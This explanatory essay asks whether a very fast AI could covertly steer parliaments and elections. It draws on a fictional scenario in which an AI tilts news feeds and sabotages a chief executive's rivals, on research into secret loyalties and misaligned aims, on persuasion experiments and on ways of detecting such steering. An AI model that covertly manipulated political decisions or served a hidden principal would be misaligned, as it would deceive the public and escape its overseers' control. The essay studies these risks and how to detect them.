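# Whether a very fast AI could covertly steer political decisions, and how that would be detected

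## The claim and what would have to be true for it to hold

In covert political steering by artificial intelligence, an AI system would change what a parliament, a government or an electorate decides, towards an aim that the people deciding do not know about. The systems that could do this are mainly large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to write, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Some legislators and officials already draft with them. Such a system could influence politics without a vote or an office, because most of what happens before a vote consists of words, such as speeches, briefings, amendments, lists of options, news stories and posts. The claim is that an AI that thinks far faster than people could work on enough of this material to settle the outcome without anyone noticing.

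### A story about a chief executive

In Alex Kastner's story *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), the chief executive of a fictional company called OpenBrain ends up running the United States without a coup and without standing for election. The story was published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is set in the world of the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain builds AIs that come to outdo people at every task. By late 2028, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-5, is used throughout the economy and the government. Everyone with ambition has delegated part of their decision-making to it, and it writes their speeches and suggests what they should post. It gives better help to the chief executive and his allies than to everyone else, and it subtly sabotages his rivals at pivotal moments. It also runs the ranking algorithms of most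 social media sites, or writes the code for them, and it moves favorable stories about him slightly up the rankings and unfavorable ones slightly down.

The public comes to think of him as the most capable figure around. A politician close to him wins the presidential election and makes him a special adviser. He then replaces the president's other advisers, one by one, with people loyal to him, until he, rather than the president, makes the decisions. Kastner considers this route more plausible than a military coup, which would provoke turmoil and resistance.

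The story illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it. Kastner states its assumptions: developers can give an AI the goals they want, nobody can reliably check which goals an AI has, one company is far ahead of the rest, and that company's head is hungry for power. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AIs do not themselves take over. Those guesses cover every route to dictatorship, including weapons, so they are not estimates of the chance of success through speeches and news feeds alone. The story gives no figures for how many votes the tilted feeds moved or how much worse a rival's speech had to be. Its most disputed step is the assumption that nudges too small to notice can swing an election.

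### Fast, clever or numerous

Agent-5 is quick, but it is also cleverer than any person and runs on data centres full of hardware, so its success cannot show what speed contributes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated these advantages in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence, in the definition that *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes from the book, "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". It is a mind like ours with the clock turned up. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces Bostrom's illustrations. At ten thousand times human speed, a simulated human brain would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon; at a million times, it would get through a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. A friend's dropped teacup would take hours to reach the carpet.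 (From table height it would be nearer one hour, but the point stands.)

The factor of ten thousand also appears in an argument about hardware. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with the fastest neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. If a machine needed a thousand switchings in a row to do the work of one neural firing, a billion switchings a second would still amount to a million firings, ten thousand times the neuron's rate. This argument concerns the limits set by physics, not the speed of any existing AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on which Kastner drew, the research organisation Forethought gives a lower estimate. It expects advanced AI to do a month's or a year's thinking in a day, a speed advantage of roughly 30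 to 365, meaning that the AI completes the same thinking or writing that many times faster than a person. At Bostrom's ten thousand, an AI could do 5,000 hours of work during a half-hour committee recess, or about two and a half years of office days.

Speed superintelligence is easy to confuse with Bostrom's other two kinds. A quality superintelligence has thoughts that people could not have however long they tried, just as a chimpanzee could not do algebra if given more time. A collective superintelligence is a large number of ordinary minds working together, which helps most when a job splits into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding one fact on the internet, which a person running at ten times normal speed would do ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would be only slightly faster than one. In politics, a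 collective superintelligence would suit writing a different letter to each of 50,000 voters. Speed would suit rewriting an amendment repeatedly in the minutes before a vote to meet each new objection. Spotting a coalition that no whip or lobbyist could have thought of would take quality.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists separately the rate at which an AI takes in and puts out information, the rate at which it reasons, and the ability to copy it exactly, memories included. These overlap in real systems, since more computing power can provide either faster thought or more thought in parallel, but the distinction matters because it determines how strong the claim is. An AI with only a speed advantage can produce only what a large enough human staff could have produced with enough time, but it can finish the work before the vote. Speed alone would therefore be enough to steer political decisions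 only if political outcomes are limited by a lack of thinking time, and more of it on one side would change them.

### Four words for influence

When a parliament is deciding whether to license a power station, a speech arguing that the station will lower household bills is persuasion, because it gives members a reason they can weigh. If the speechwriter invents the savings figure, the speech becomes manipulation, which works by deceiving people or getting round their judgement. An adviser who leaves a cheaper alternative off the list of options, or gets the vote scheduled before the cost report arrives, is agenda-setting, which means deciding which questions people take up, in what order and with which choices. Agenda-setting can work without changing any member's opinion of the station.

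Any of these kinds of influence can be covert, meaning that its source, aim or extent is hidden from the people it acts on. An entirely truthful speech is covert influence if its author secretly works for the station's builder. Agenda-setting is not covert when a committee chair openly sets the order of business. Steering is the result of covert influence when a collective decision comes out closer to an aim the deciders have not been told about. An AI could steer a parliament without lying, by choosing the true arguments that helped its aim and giving the other side a weaker selection. Fact-checking is therefore a poor defence against covert steering, however useful it is against manipulation.

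### Where the hidden aim could come from

An AI that steers must be steering towards something, and the aim has three possible sources.

The aim to steer political decisions could come from the model itself. Training shapes an AI's behaviour without showing anyone all the goals that result, so a system may end up with aims its developers never chose. Researchers call this misalignment. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom counted social manipulation among the "superpowers" that such an AI might use to win support and escape control.

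The aim may instead belong to an insider who has given the AI a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person's or group's interests while appearing to serve its users. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy and thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also secure its loyalty. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), call the beneficiary the principal. Their longer definition, in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, requires that someone intentionally caused the disposition and that operators, auditors and users do not know about it.

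The word "intentionally" excludes some troubling cases. In July 2025 it came out that Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour, called it unintended and attributed it to the model's information about its origin. If that is right, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty in the strict sense, but people who asked those questions still got answers that drew on Musk's views.

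*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts secret loyalties along two scales: how wide a range of situations triggers the loyalty, and how much freedom the model has in choosing how to act on it. A model that inserts one fixed sentence praising a minister whenever a certain password appears would be at the narrow end. Agent-5 is at the far end of both scales, because it looks for openings in every conversation and chooses its own methods. On the commercial side, Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) points out that companies can build AI agents that favour the company over the user, and that no rule requires them to disclose the conflict of interest.

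The remaining source is an outside user, someone with an ordinary account or a downloaded model who asks for, say, a thousand letters to the editor. In this case the user has the hidden aim, not the AI. Only this version already has a substantial record, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several accounts of it, including a Clemson University analysis of a political campaign that AI bots ran on X in 2024. A worse variant is an outsider who gains control of a system that many people consult. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people increasingly rely on AI for political information, and that whoever captured such a system could use that reliance for mass persuasion.

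Outside users have a limited advantage because their opponents can open accounts too. If two campaigns use the same AI, much of what it does for one may cancel what it does for the other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) observes that in such a contest the leverage passes to whoever builds and controls the system. Kastner's plot depends on this. Agent-5 helps everyone, so the only effect left after the cancelling comes from helping some people better than others.

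Watching the AI may not reveal the source of the steering. Kastner concedes that an AI loyal to the chief executive and an AI using him for its own ends would look basically identical from outside. Investigators would find different evidence, though. An outside user leaves accounts and payments. An insider has to tamper with something, and the AI's loyalty is to a particular person, whose name auditors can test for. Kwon and colleagues argue that this gives defenders a practical place to start, which they lack when misalignment arises by itself. The penalties that might deter each source also differ. The table of attackers in *AI Integrity* (2026) lists criminal prosecution for an insider who is caught, diplomatic costs or sanctions for a state, and retraining or shutdown for a misaligned AI.

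### Four conditions

Whatever the source, the claim holds only if four things are true together.

1. Access: the AI's output reaches the people, documents or news feeds on which the decision depends.
2. Effect: that output changes something when it arrives, such as a reader's opinion, the wording of a clause or the choice of options.
3. Accumulation: the changes add up, against opposition and chance, to a decision that would otherwise have gone the other way.
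4. Concealment: nobody in a position to object finds out in time to stop or reverse it.

Because all four conditions have to hold, confidence in the claim should be lower than confidence in any one of them. Someone who gives each condition an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the claim about 41%, and at 50% each, about 6%. These figures are illustrative, and the true values will vary greatly with the decision. Changing the result of a five-to-four committee vote requires changing one person's mind, which a single well-placed briefing might do. Swinging a national election requires changing very many minds, and controlling decisions for years requires the conditions to keep holding while people get more chances to become suspicious.

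Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. A bigger effect on each reader makes accumulation easier but concealment harder. Wide access also makes concealment harder, because an AI that writes for every politician leaves behind many speeches, and somebody could compare the allies' speeches with the rivals'. Kastner's story avoids these conflicts through its assumptions. Nobody can check the AI's goals, so concealment holds, and no other company is close enough to supply the rivals with an equally good adviser, so the advantage accumulates. Without the company's lead, both concealment and accumulation would be harder to sustain.

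### What "undetected" can mean

Concealment needs one more distinction, since three different things might go unseen.

First, the AI's presence can be hidden. Readers may think a constituent wrote a letter, or that many different people are posting from a group of accounts, when a machine wrote all of it. Detectors for this trace the text by looking for statistical signs of machine writing, wording that recurs across supposedly independent authors, or the accounts behind it.

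Those detectors would be useless against Agent-5, because everybody in the story knows that it writes the speeches but not what its aim is. To find a hidden aim, auditors have to compare outputs over many matched cases or look for the aim inside the model. For instance, they could make the same request on behalf of two rival politicians and measure whether the help is equally good. Similarly, Grok 4's users knew that they were talking to an AI from Musk's company, but they could not tell from that whose opinions it was looking up.

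The last is the AI's effect. People may know that an AI is involved, and even which way it leans, without knowing whether it changed the result. In the story, the public sees that the chief executive is popular and credits his talent. Detecting an effect requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can do this in an experiment by giving some people the AI's text and others none, and a legislature can do it in part by keeping records of who proposed which words and when. The comparison is much harder for a single election, because it happens only once.

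## What speed adds to persuasion and what it cannot hurry

Researchers have made that comparison many times for one channel of influence, written conversations in which one side tries to change the other's mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and seven colleagues tested AI systems against people who argue competitively or professionally. They then slowed the AI to a human pace to see how much of its lead remained.

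### Debaters and canvassers against AI

The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. It preregistered each experiment, filing the design and planned analysis before collecting data. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a randomly chosen partner, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or a machine. A typical conversation took six exchanges and 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the team measured persuasion as the difference from that group in percentage points (pp), meaning points on the 0 to 100 scale.

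The human side included 132 ordinary survey workers and 87 "selected laypeople", the best of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament. It also included 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000 on top of a bonus for each conversation. After the AI had beaten them, 43 came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could argue with it and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The last group was 19 professional fundraising canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

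| Persuaders | Shift in opinion against the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The AI moved opinion by about 13 percentage points (pp). Its 4.6 pp lead over the debaters is pooled across experiments; in the debaters' own experiment, the lead was 6.0 pp. The team estimated the effect of every human persuader in the first two experiments, and the highest of the 318 estimates was 4 pp below the AI's average. Among participants who started out against a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

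The AI's lead was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, falling from 7.0 percentage points at the low end of the knowledge range to 5.4 at the high end. The averages therefore probably overstate the lead an AI would have with ministers and committee members, who usually know their subject better than survey participants do.

### The same AI at human speed

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second, so its throughput, the amount of text or information a persuader delivers in a given time, was far higher. To test whether throughput explained the result, the team added an AI whose messages averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds. This slowed AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. It kept people talking for as many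 exchanges as the fast AI did, so shorter conversations do not explain why the lead disappeared.

The test slowed the AI's replies and shortened them at the same time, so it cannot show how an AI would have done with 294 words after a minute and a half, or with 55 words immediately. Length probably mattered more than delay, since 55 words leave little room for evidence. The test also did not vary how fast the AI thought, because the software only delayed each reply. It therefore does not address Bostrom's claim about a superfast mind, which concerns speed of thought.

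The chat software also slowed the human persuaders. It blocked pasting to keep out AI-written text, and it stopped them from typing while they waited for an answer. A campaign office that could paste in prepared paragraphs could make up part of the difference in throughput without any AI.

Reading speed also limits how quickly a message can be delivered. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, a 294-word message takes about 74 seconds to read and a 54-word message about 14. Counting both writing and reading time, a participant received roughly 30 words a minute from a debater and just under 240 from the AI. The AI wrote more than 500 times as fast as the debater but delivered its words only about eight times as fast. The participant would not have noticed if the AI had written a thousand times faster still.

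### Whether more claims persuade more

Hackenburg's team thinks that higher throughput makes an AI more persuasive by letting it make more factual claims, whether or not they are true. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants hardly noticed the false claims, since the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with the feeling that the partner had made things up. Participants also rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, roughly twice the drop in how understood they felt.

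The team does not know why claims persuade. Each one may add a little, a long list may be more likely to include an argument that suits a particular reader, or people may take its length as a sign of a strong case.

The team's figures only partly fit this account. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they ended up making around five. They then tied with an AI that made 12, so they may have been more persuasive per claim. Volume may also have no effect when the adviser isn't trying to persuade. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an AI adviser that had not been told to persuade wrote 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for human advisers, yet the amount of a £97 lottery prize that people pledged to charity did not differ significantly.

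A second large comparison casts more doubt on the explanation. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le of Yale University tested seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 people. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition rose by 20.3 points after a conversation with an AI, and by 13.5 points after a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. An AI arguing against a higher minimum wage moved 13.6% of participants, and an advertisement arguing the same moved 5.9%. The 5.9% figure comes from an earlier study, adjusted to fit the new participants, because a technical fault had replaced the team's own video with a blank page.

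These figures count people who changed sides, so they can't be compared directly with Hackenburg's, which are points on an attitude scale. The AI also typically wrote 614 words in the first experiment, while a one-minute video has room for perhaps 150 spoken words, so some of the AI's advantage may come from spending longer with the audience. Still, a campaign can show a video to millions of people who wouldn't agree to a seven-turn conversation about tuition fees.

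Chen, Kalla and Le told half of their chatbots to persuade with information, using the instruction that had worked best in earlier research, but the instruction made no difference overall. In the second experiment, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations changed more minds when they urged people to do something, such as phoning a representative, but not when they included more explicit sources and numbers. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so they cannot say that the urging caused the change.

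The two sets of results are compatible if much of the benefit comes from delivering more argument than a person could type, and if adding more facts to an already long message helps some models and hurts others. That is a guess, which an experiment could test by varying length, delay and number of claims separately. The comparison with people has changed since older models were studied. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies of those models and found no consistent difference between AI and human persuaders.

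### Ten thousand hours between two messages

An AI thinking at Bostrom's 10,000 times human speed could do 10,000 hours of thinking, or about five working years, in the hour between two messages. A human speechwriter given five years to answer one email could read everything the recipient had ever published, write thousands of replies and argue against each of them. It is far from obvious that the final reply would be much more persuasive than the one written in the first afternoon.

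The closest thing to a test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 76,977 people in Britain. At each turn of a conversation, the AI produced at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, trained on past conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 percentage points for models that anyone can download and modify, but only about 0.6 points for the leading commercial ones. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies were too similar for the choice to make much difference. Other ways of improving the AI also had modest effects. Training with ten times as much computing power added an estimated 1.6 points, and tailoring arguments to the individual never added more than 1 point.

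Choosing among twelve drafts is a narrow kind of thinking and takes far less work than five years would allow. An AI with that much time might find an argument nobody had thought of. But the little evidence available suggests small returns per message, and some of what a persuader most needs to know can't be worked out by thinking, however fast. If a committee member is wavering because of a conversation with her party leader this morning, the AI has to hear about it from someone. In an hour, it still gets only an hour's worth of phone calls, opinion polls and news.

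Persuasion can also succeed without speed. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of how fraudsters build trust, 22 volunteers exchanged messages for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, without knowing that either was a machine. At the end, 46% agreed to install a harmless app when the AI asked, and 18% when the human did. The AI had to write briefly and wait before answering to pass as a person, so it gave up its advantage in speed and volume. Volunteers praised it as a good listener. The percentages are rough because only 22 people took part, but they suggest that patience and constant attention can persuade people in ways that a 14-minute debate does not measure.

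An AI that hides its presence in a live chat also has to hide its speed. Participants in Hackenburg's 2026 experiments rated a slowed AI 7.5 points more human-like than a fast one. An AI that people consult openly doesn't need to hide its speed, and neither does one that drafts for a politician, because the audience never sees how long the writing took. But an AI that people consult openly may be less persuasive if they are on their guard. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in which warnings about AI persuasion weakened its effect.

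### How long the change lasts

Most of these effects fade. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. For the 2026 experiments, the team asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again in September, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

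Research on hostility between parties has found similar results. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes an experiment in which Democrats spent five minutes talking to a chatbot about how Republicans think about the environment. A week later, they still felt very slightly warmer towards Republicans. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) also used conversations with AI, and most of the effects did not last.

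An effect of 1.9 pp remained most of a year after one 14-minute chat, which is more than sceptics about persuasion might have expected and is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But it will have little influence on a parliamentary vote held ten months after the conversation. Timing therefore matters more than it appears to from the immediate figures, and speed helps with timing. On the eve of a vote, an AI can answer an objection raised that afternoon, so the effect has little time to decay before the vote. Maintaining a shift in opinion for years would require repeated conversations with the same people, and it is still an open question whether the effects of those conversations add up or wear off.

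### A hundred-day bill

Legislation shows the limits of speed more plainly. Suppose a bill takes 100 days from proposal to vote, with 20 spent on analysis and drafting and 80 on notice periods, hearings, bargaining and reading time. An AI working at 10,000 times human speed would do the 20 days' work in about three minutes, but the bill would still take 80 days.

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of a process can run *s* times faster, the whole process runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. With *p* at 0.2, the whole process can never run more than 1.25 times faster, however large *s* becomes. An AI only ten times faster than a person would already cut the time the bill takes to 82 days, so making the AI another thousand times faster would save only two more days.

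The 80 days are slow because people are doing the work. If members let AI systems read the bill, answer the consultation and bargain over the clauses, more of the process could speed up. If 80 of the 100 days could be sped up, the same AI would finish in 20. But the days saved are also days in which somebody might have read the text and asked who wanted a particular clause. Kastner's story assumes delegation on this scale, and without it Agent-5 would spend most of its time waiting.

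The calculation covers only how soon the bill passes, though, not who shapes it. An AI that finishes its analysis on the first morning can spend the rest of the 100 days presenting it to people, starting while a rival that relies on human staff is still preparing. Opponents with a similar AI would be only minutes behind.

### The case that persuasion has a ceiling

The best-known argument that AI will not become an overwhelming persuader predates these results. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades because people and organisations adapt slowly. They accept that machines outpace people at chess, but write that "speed limitations are irrelevant in most areas" because few real tasks depend on fast reactions or long chains of rapid calculation.

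They name persuasion as an area where human performance is already close to the limit, because chance decides so much of the outcome. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They also explained in advance why some experiments would not count. People lose nothing by telling a researcher that they have changed their minds, and they give to charity of their own accord, so persuading someone to donate a £20 bonus is not evidence that a chatbot could talk them into something harmful.

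The fourth of Hackenburg's 2026 experiments is of this kind. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI raised 21 pence more per person than the control group, and the canvassers raised just under 7 pence more. The AI clearly outperformed professionals at raising real money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted charitable gifts. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

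Other experiments come closer to the prediction but still fall short of it. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct quiz answers and had a persuader argue for the wrong answer to some questions. On those questions, an AI cut accuracy by 15.1 points and human persuaders by 7.8, so the AI cost its listeners more money. But the people who gave wrong answers believed they were earning money, not sacrificing it, and the human persuaders had a cash incentive but no training. The AI's effect also shrank by about a point with each question as participants discovered that it was unreliable, while the human persuaders' effect did not shrink.

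In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave an AI a hidden goal and had it talk to people about public policy, investments and health supplements. Some of the 10,101 participants read one-sided information cards instead. In the investment task, people who had talked to the AI were more likely than those who had read the cards to stake a small bonus on the strategy they had chosen. The study did not compare the AI with trained people. The researchers also say that deliberately causing participants real harm would be indefensible. This rules out the most direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which may stay untested outside criminal cases.

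Their forecast still stands as worded, because no experiment has yet pitted the AI against the opponent they had in mind, a team with tools. The ban on pasting denied the debaters even a simple tool. But the reasoning behind the forecast looks weaker. If people were already close to the limit of persuasion, an AI could not have moved opinion 4 percentage points further than coached debating champions on topics the champions had chosen. Speed also turned out to matter in at least one ordinary activity, typing to another person.

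Self-interest may be a poor guide to the limits of political persuasion, because a voter can change their view on a power station with almost no personal consequences and need not be acting against any interest. The sceptics' prediction does offer some reassurance when an AI nudges a minister towards a policy that will lose her the next election. An AI with a hidden aim also does not seem to need crude methods. In the policy conversations of Akbulut and colleagues, an AI instructed to manipulate used tactics such as guilt and fear in 30% of its replies, and an AI given only the hidden goal used them in 9%, but the two were about equally persuasive.

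People's limited attention is a firmer obstacle. Nearly all of these results come from people who were paid by researchers to sit through a conversation with a stranger, and Hackenburg's team doubts that people would readily spend 14 minutes on political argument outside a study. A change in measured opinion also doesn't reliably predict a change in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg's team, summarising that work, notes that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that the fact-heavy conversations that change opinions most do less to make people act.

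## Writing the words of politicians

An AI that writes for a politician reaches the colleagues, officials and journalists who already listen to that politician. They take the words to be the politician's own, whoever drafted them.

### From the brief to the newspaper

Suppose a minister has to speak in parliament in favour of licensing the power station from the earlier example. An aide writes a brief of a few lines, covering the audience, the government's position and the points to make. Somebody turns the brief into a draft, which the aide and the minister edit. The minister delivers the speech, official reporters publish a transcript, and journalists quote a sentence or two.

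A drafter with a hidden aim could add a claim, such as a figure for the saving on household bills. The drafter could also frame the question as one about bills, jobs or dependence on foreign gas, or add a commitment, such as a date by which the government will decide.

Most of a speech's frame comes from the brief, so an aide who asks an AI what the speech should be about may get the frame from the AI before drafting begins. Claims get in most easily during drafting, because the drafter has to add material to turn five lines into ten minutes of speech. Editing can also introduce a commitment, though it looks safer than drafting. For example, a request to make a passage stronger can turn "we hope to decide by the summer" into "we will decide by the summer". The minister can still drop a line at delivery, but afterwards the official record attributes every word to the minister. A drafter who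 wanted influence outside the chamber would put the most effort into the line that journalists were most likely to quote.

In November 2026, Downing Street had to explain why an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had used ChatGPT on a speech for the Welsh Labour conference. A fellow passenger had photographed the aide doing so on a train. *No 10 says PM writes ‘most of his own speeches’* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that the aide had asked how to make the speech "a little more emotive". Downing Street replied that the aide wanted feedback on a finished draft, and *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work* (AFP, 2026) relays a Press Association report that none of the suggestions reached the final version. The photograph exposed the use of ChatGPT, which nobody could have discovered from the speech itself if that report is correct.

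In July 2026, Bill Oliver, a member of the provincial legislature of New Brunswick in Canada, was speaking about the dangers of creating advocacy offices when he read out "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section" (Beschizza, 2026, *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all*). This was the chatbot's introduction to its rewrite, which Oliver seems not to have edited. He later confirmed that he had used AI to prepare the speech, according to CBC's *MLA under scrutiny after reading AI-written speech in New Brunswick Legislature* (2026). The chatbot's sentence implies that somebody had asked for at least one revision, so the argument may well have been Oliver's own. But a speaker who doesn't notice a sentence addressed to him probably wouldn't notice if the AI had altered one of his claims.

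### How common AI drafting is

In September 2026 *The Economist* published the broadest count so far. It ran contributions of more than 100 words from the official records of several parliaments through Pangram, a program that estimates whether an AI wrote a text. In Canada's House of Commons, Pangram flagged as much as 20% of what members said in late 2025, according to *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (The Canadian Press, 2026). That was the second-highest rate in a comparison that included Britain, Australia, New Zealand and the United States. *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos* (Smith, 2026) adds that Australia was about level with Canada, while the figure for Britain's House of Commons was about a tenth, with the House of Lords somewhat higher.

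Smith, a journalist in the Canadian parliament's press gallery, thinks the Canadian figure looks high. AI detectors make mistakes, and Canadian members recite a lot of stock language from their leaders' offices, which a detector might mistake for AI writing. A smaller test in Wales partly addresses this concern. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, Allen (2026) tested whether members of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, were reading out AI-written speeches. He took 300 extracts from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and paired each with a later one of similar length and type of business. Pangram flagged none of the older extracts and 43 of the newer ones as wholly or partly AI-written. Politicians recited stock phrases before 2022 too, so such phrases alone do not seem to trigger a flag. Given no errors in the 300 older extracts, Pangram's false positive rate on such speeches (the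 share of human-written texts it wrongly flags) is probably below about 1%.

The share of flagged extracts rose from 1% in 2024–25 to 15% in early 2026 and 27% after that year's Welsh election. Allen found flagged extracts in speeches from all the major parties and in ministers' prepared answers. He could test only English, because Pangram does not cover Welsh, and he did not choose a representative sample of debate, so the 27% is not an estimate for the Senedd as a whole. The rise is more credible than the level, and written business shows a similar trend. AI-written paragraphs appeared in over 15% of British motions by 2026, according to *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026).

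Evidence on the US Congress is weaker. *how does congressmember use ai*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts words that AI systems overuse, a method its writer chose after AI detectors produced too many false positives. Such a count can show that the vocabulary of speeches has changed, but people also pick up words from what they read, and the writer accepts that the method cannot prove a rise in AI use.

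Canadian MPs told The Canadian Press whether and how they use AI. Sandra Cobena, a Conservative, thinks everybody is using it. Luc Berthold, also a Conservative, uses it for research and will keep a sentence if it is good enough. Greg Fergus, a Liberal, said he wouldn't know how to use it. Scott Reid, another Conservative, consulted it during question period, when the heckling was so loud he could hardly think. He asked which House rule the noise was breaking so that he could report it to the clerk. A researcher in an office could not easily have answered in time, so Reid benefited from the AI's speed, but the clerk could check the answer.

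None of this is evidence of steering. Politicians draft with AI because it saves time, and would do so just as often if the systems had no aims. A flagged speech may contain only points the member dictated. Members also relied on other people's words long before AI. Smith complains that Canadian backbenchers can read out speeches written by civil servants, and Allen recalls that many Welsh members used to read whatever a busy researcher had printed for them.

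Hiding the AI's part is weak evidence of steering too, because embarrassment is enough to explain it. Davey (2026), in *The Slop Gap*, argues that people who use AI throughout their own lives still expect politicians not to. Allen cites an MP who denied using AI for his speeches but admitted to a running joke with his assistant about his AI-like style. Allen would like every member to publish a statement of how their office uses AI.

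The usage figures therefore support only the first of the four conditions, access, by showing that a large amount of AI text reaches parliaments. They also suggest that a hidden aim could lie in a shared model rather than in an individual member of staff. Hundreds of researchers and civil servants each have their own opinions, and a researcher with a private agenda can tilt the speeches of one office, but a model with a hidden aim could tilt the speeches of every office that used it.

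### What an AI draft does to an opinion

Human approval should limit the damage, since politicians can delete anything they do not mean. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works, with 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers in Britain.

In the main study, 1,501 writers each gave their opinion on three policy proposals. For each proposal, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three mid-2025 AI models then wrote a paragraph based on just one of these three answers. The team asked the writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

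Writers edited the AI's paragraph 23% of the time, mostly making small changes. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. Laziness can hardly explain that, because they had already written their own. In about half of those cases, they said the AI's paragraph reflected their opinion better.

Readers who did not know who had written the paragraphs rated the same writer 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, in the AI-assisted version. They also rated that version 23.4 points more informative and found the writer more optimistic, less angry and better educated. The team excluded cases in which writers had preferred their own paragraph, so writers had let these changes through. Most writers had told the team that they did not want AI to make their political views look more extreme.

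"More extreme" here means further from the middle in the direction the writer already leaned. A supporter of the power station would sound keener on it and an opponent more hostile. All three models had much the same effect. It gives neither side an advantage, so it is not a lean (a consistent tilt towards one side), but it may still make a parliament worse at compromise. The important result for covert steering is that the writers changed little of the models' text. People who approve a paragraph that overstates their view would probably also approve one that somebody had deliberately tilted by a similar amount, though the team did not test this.

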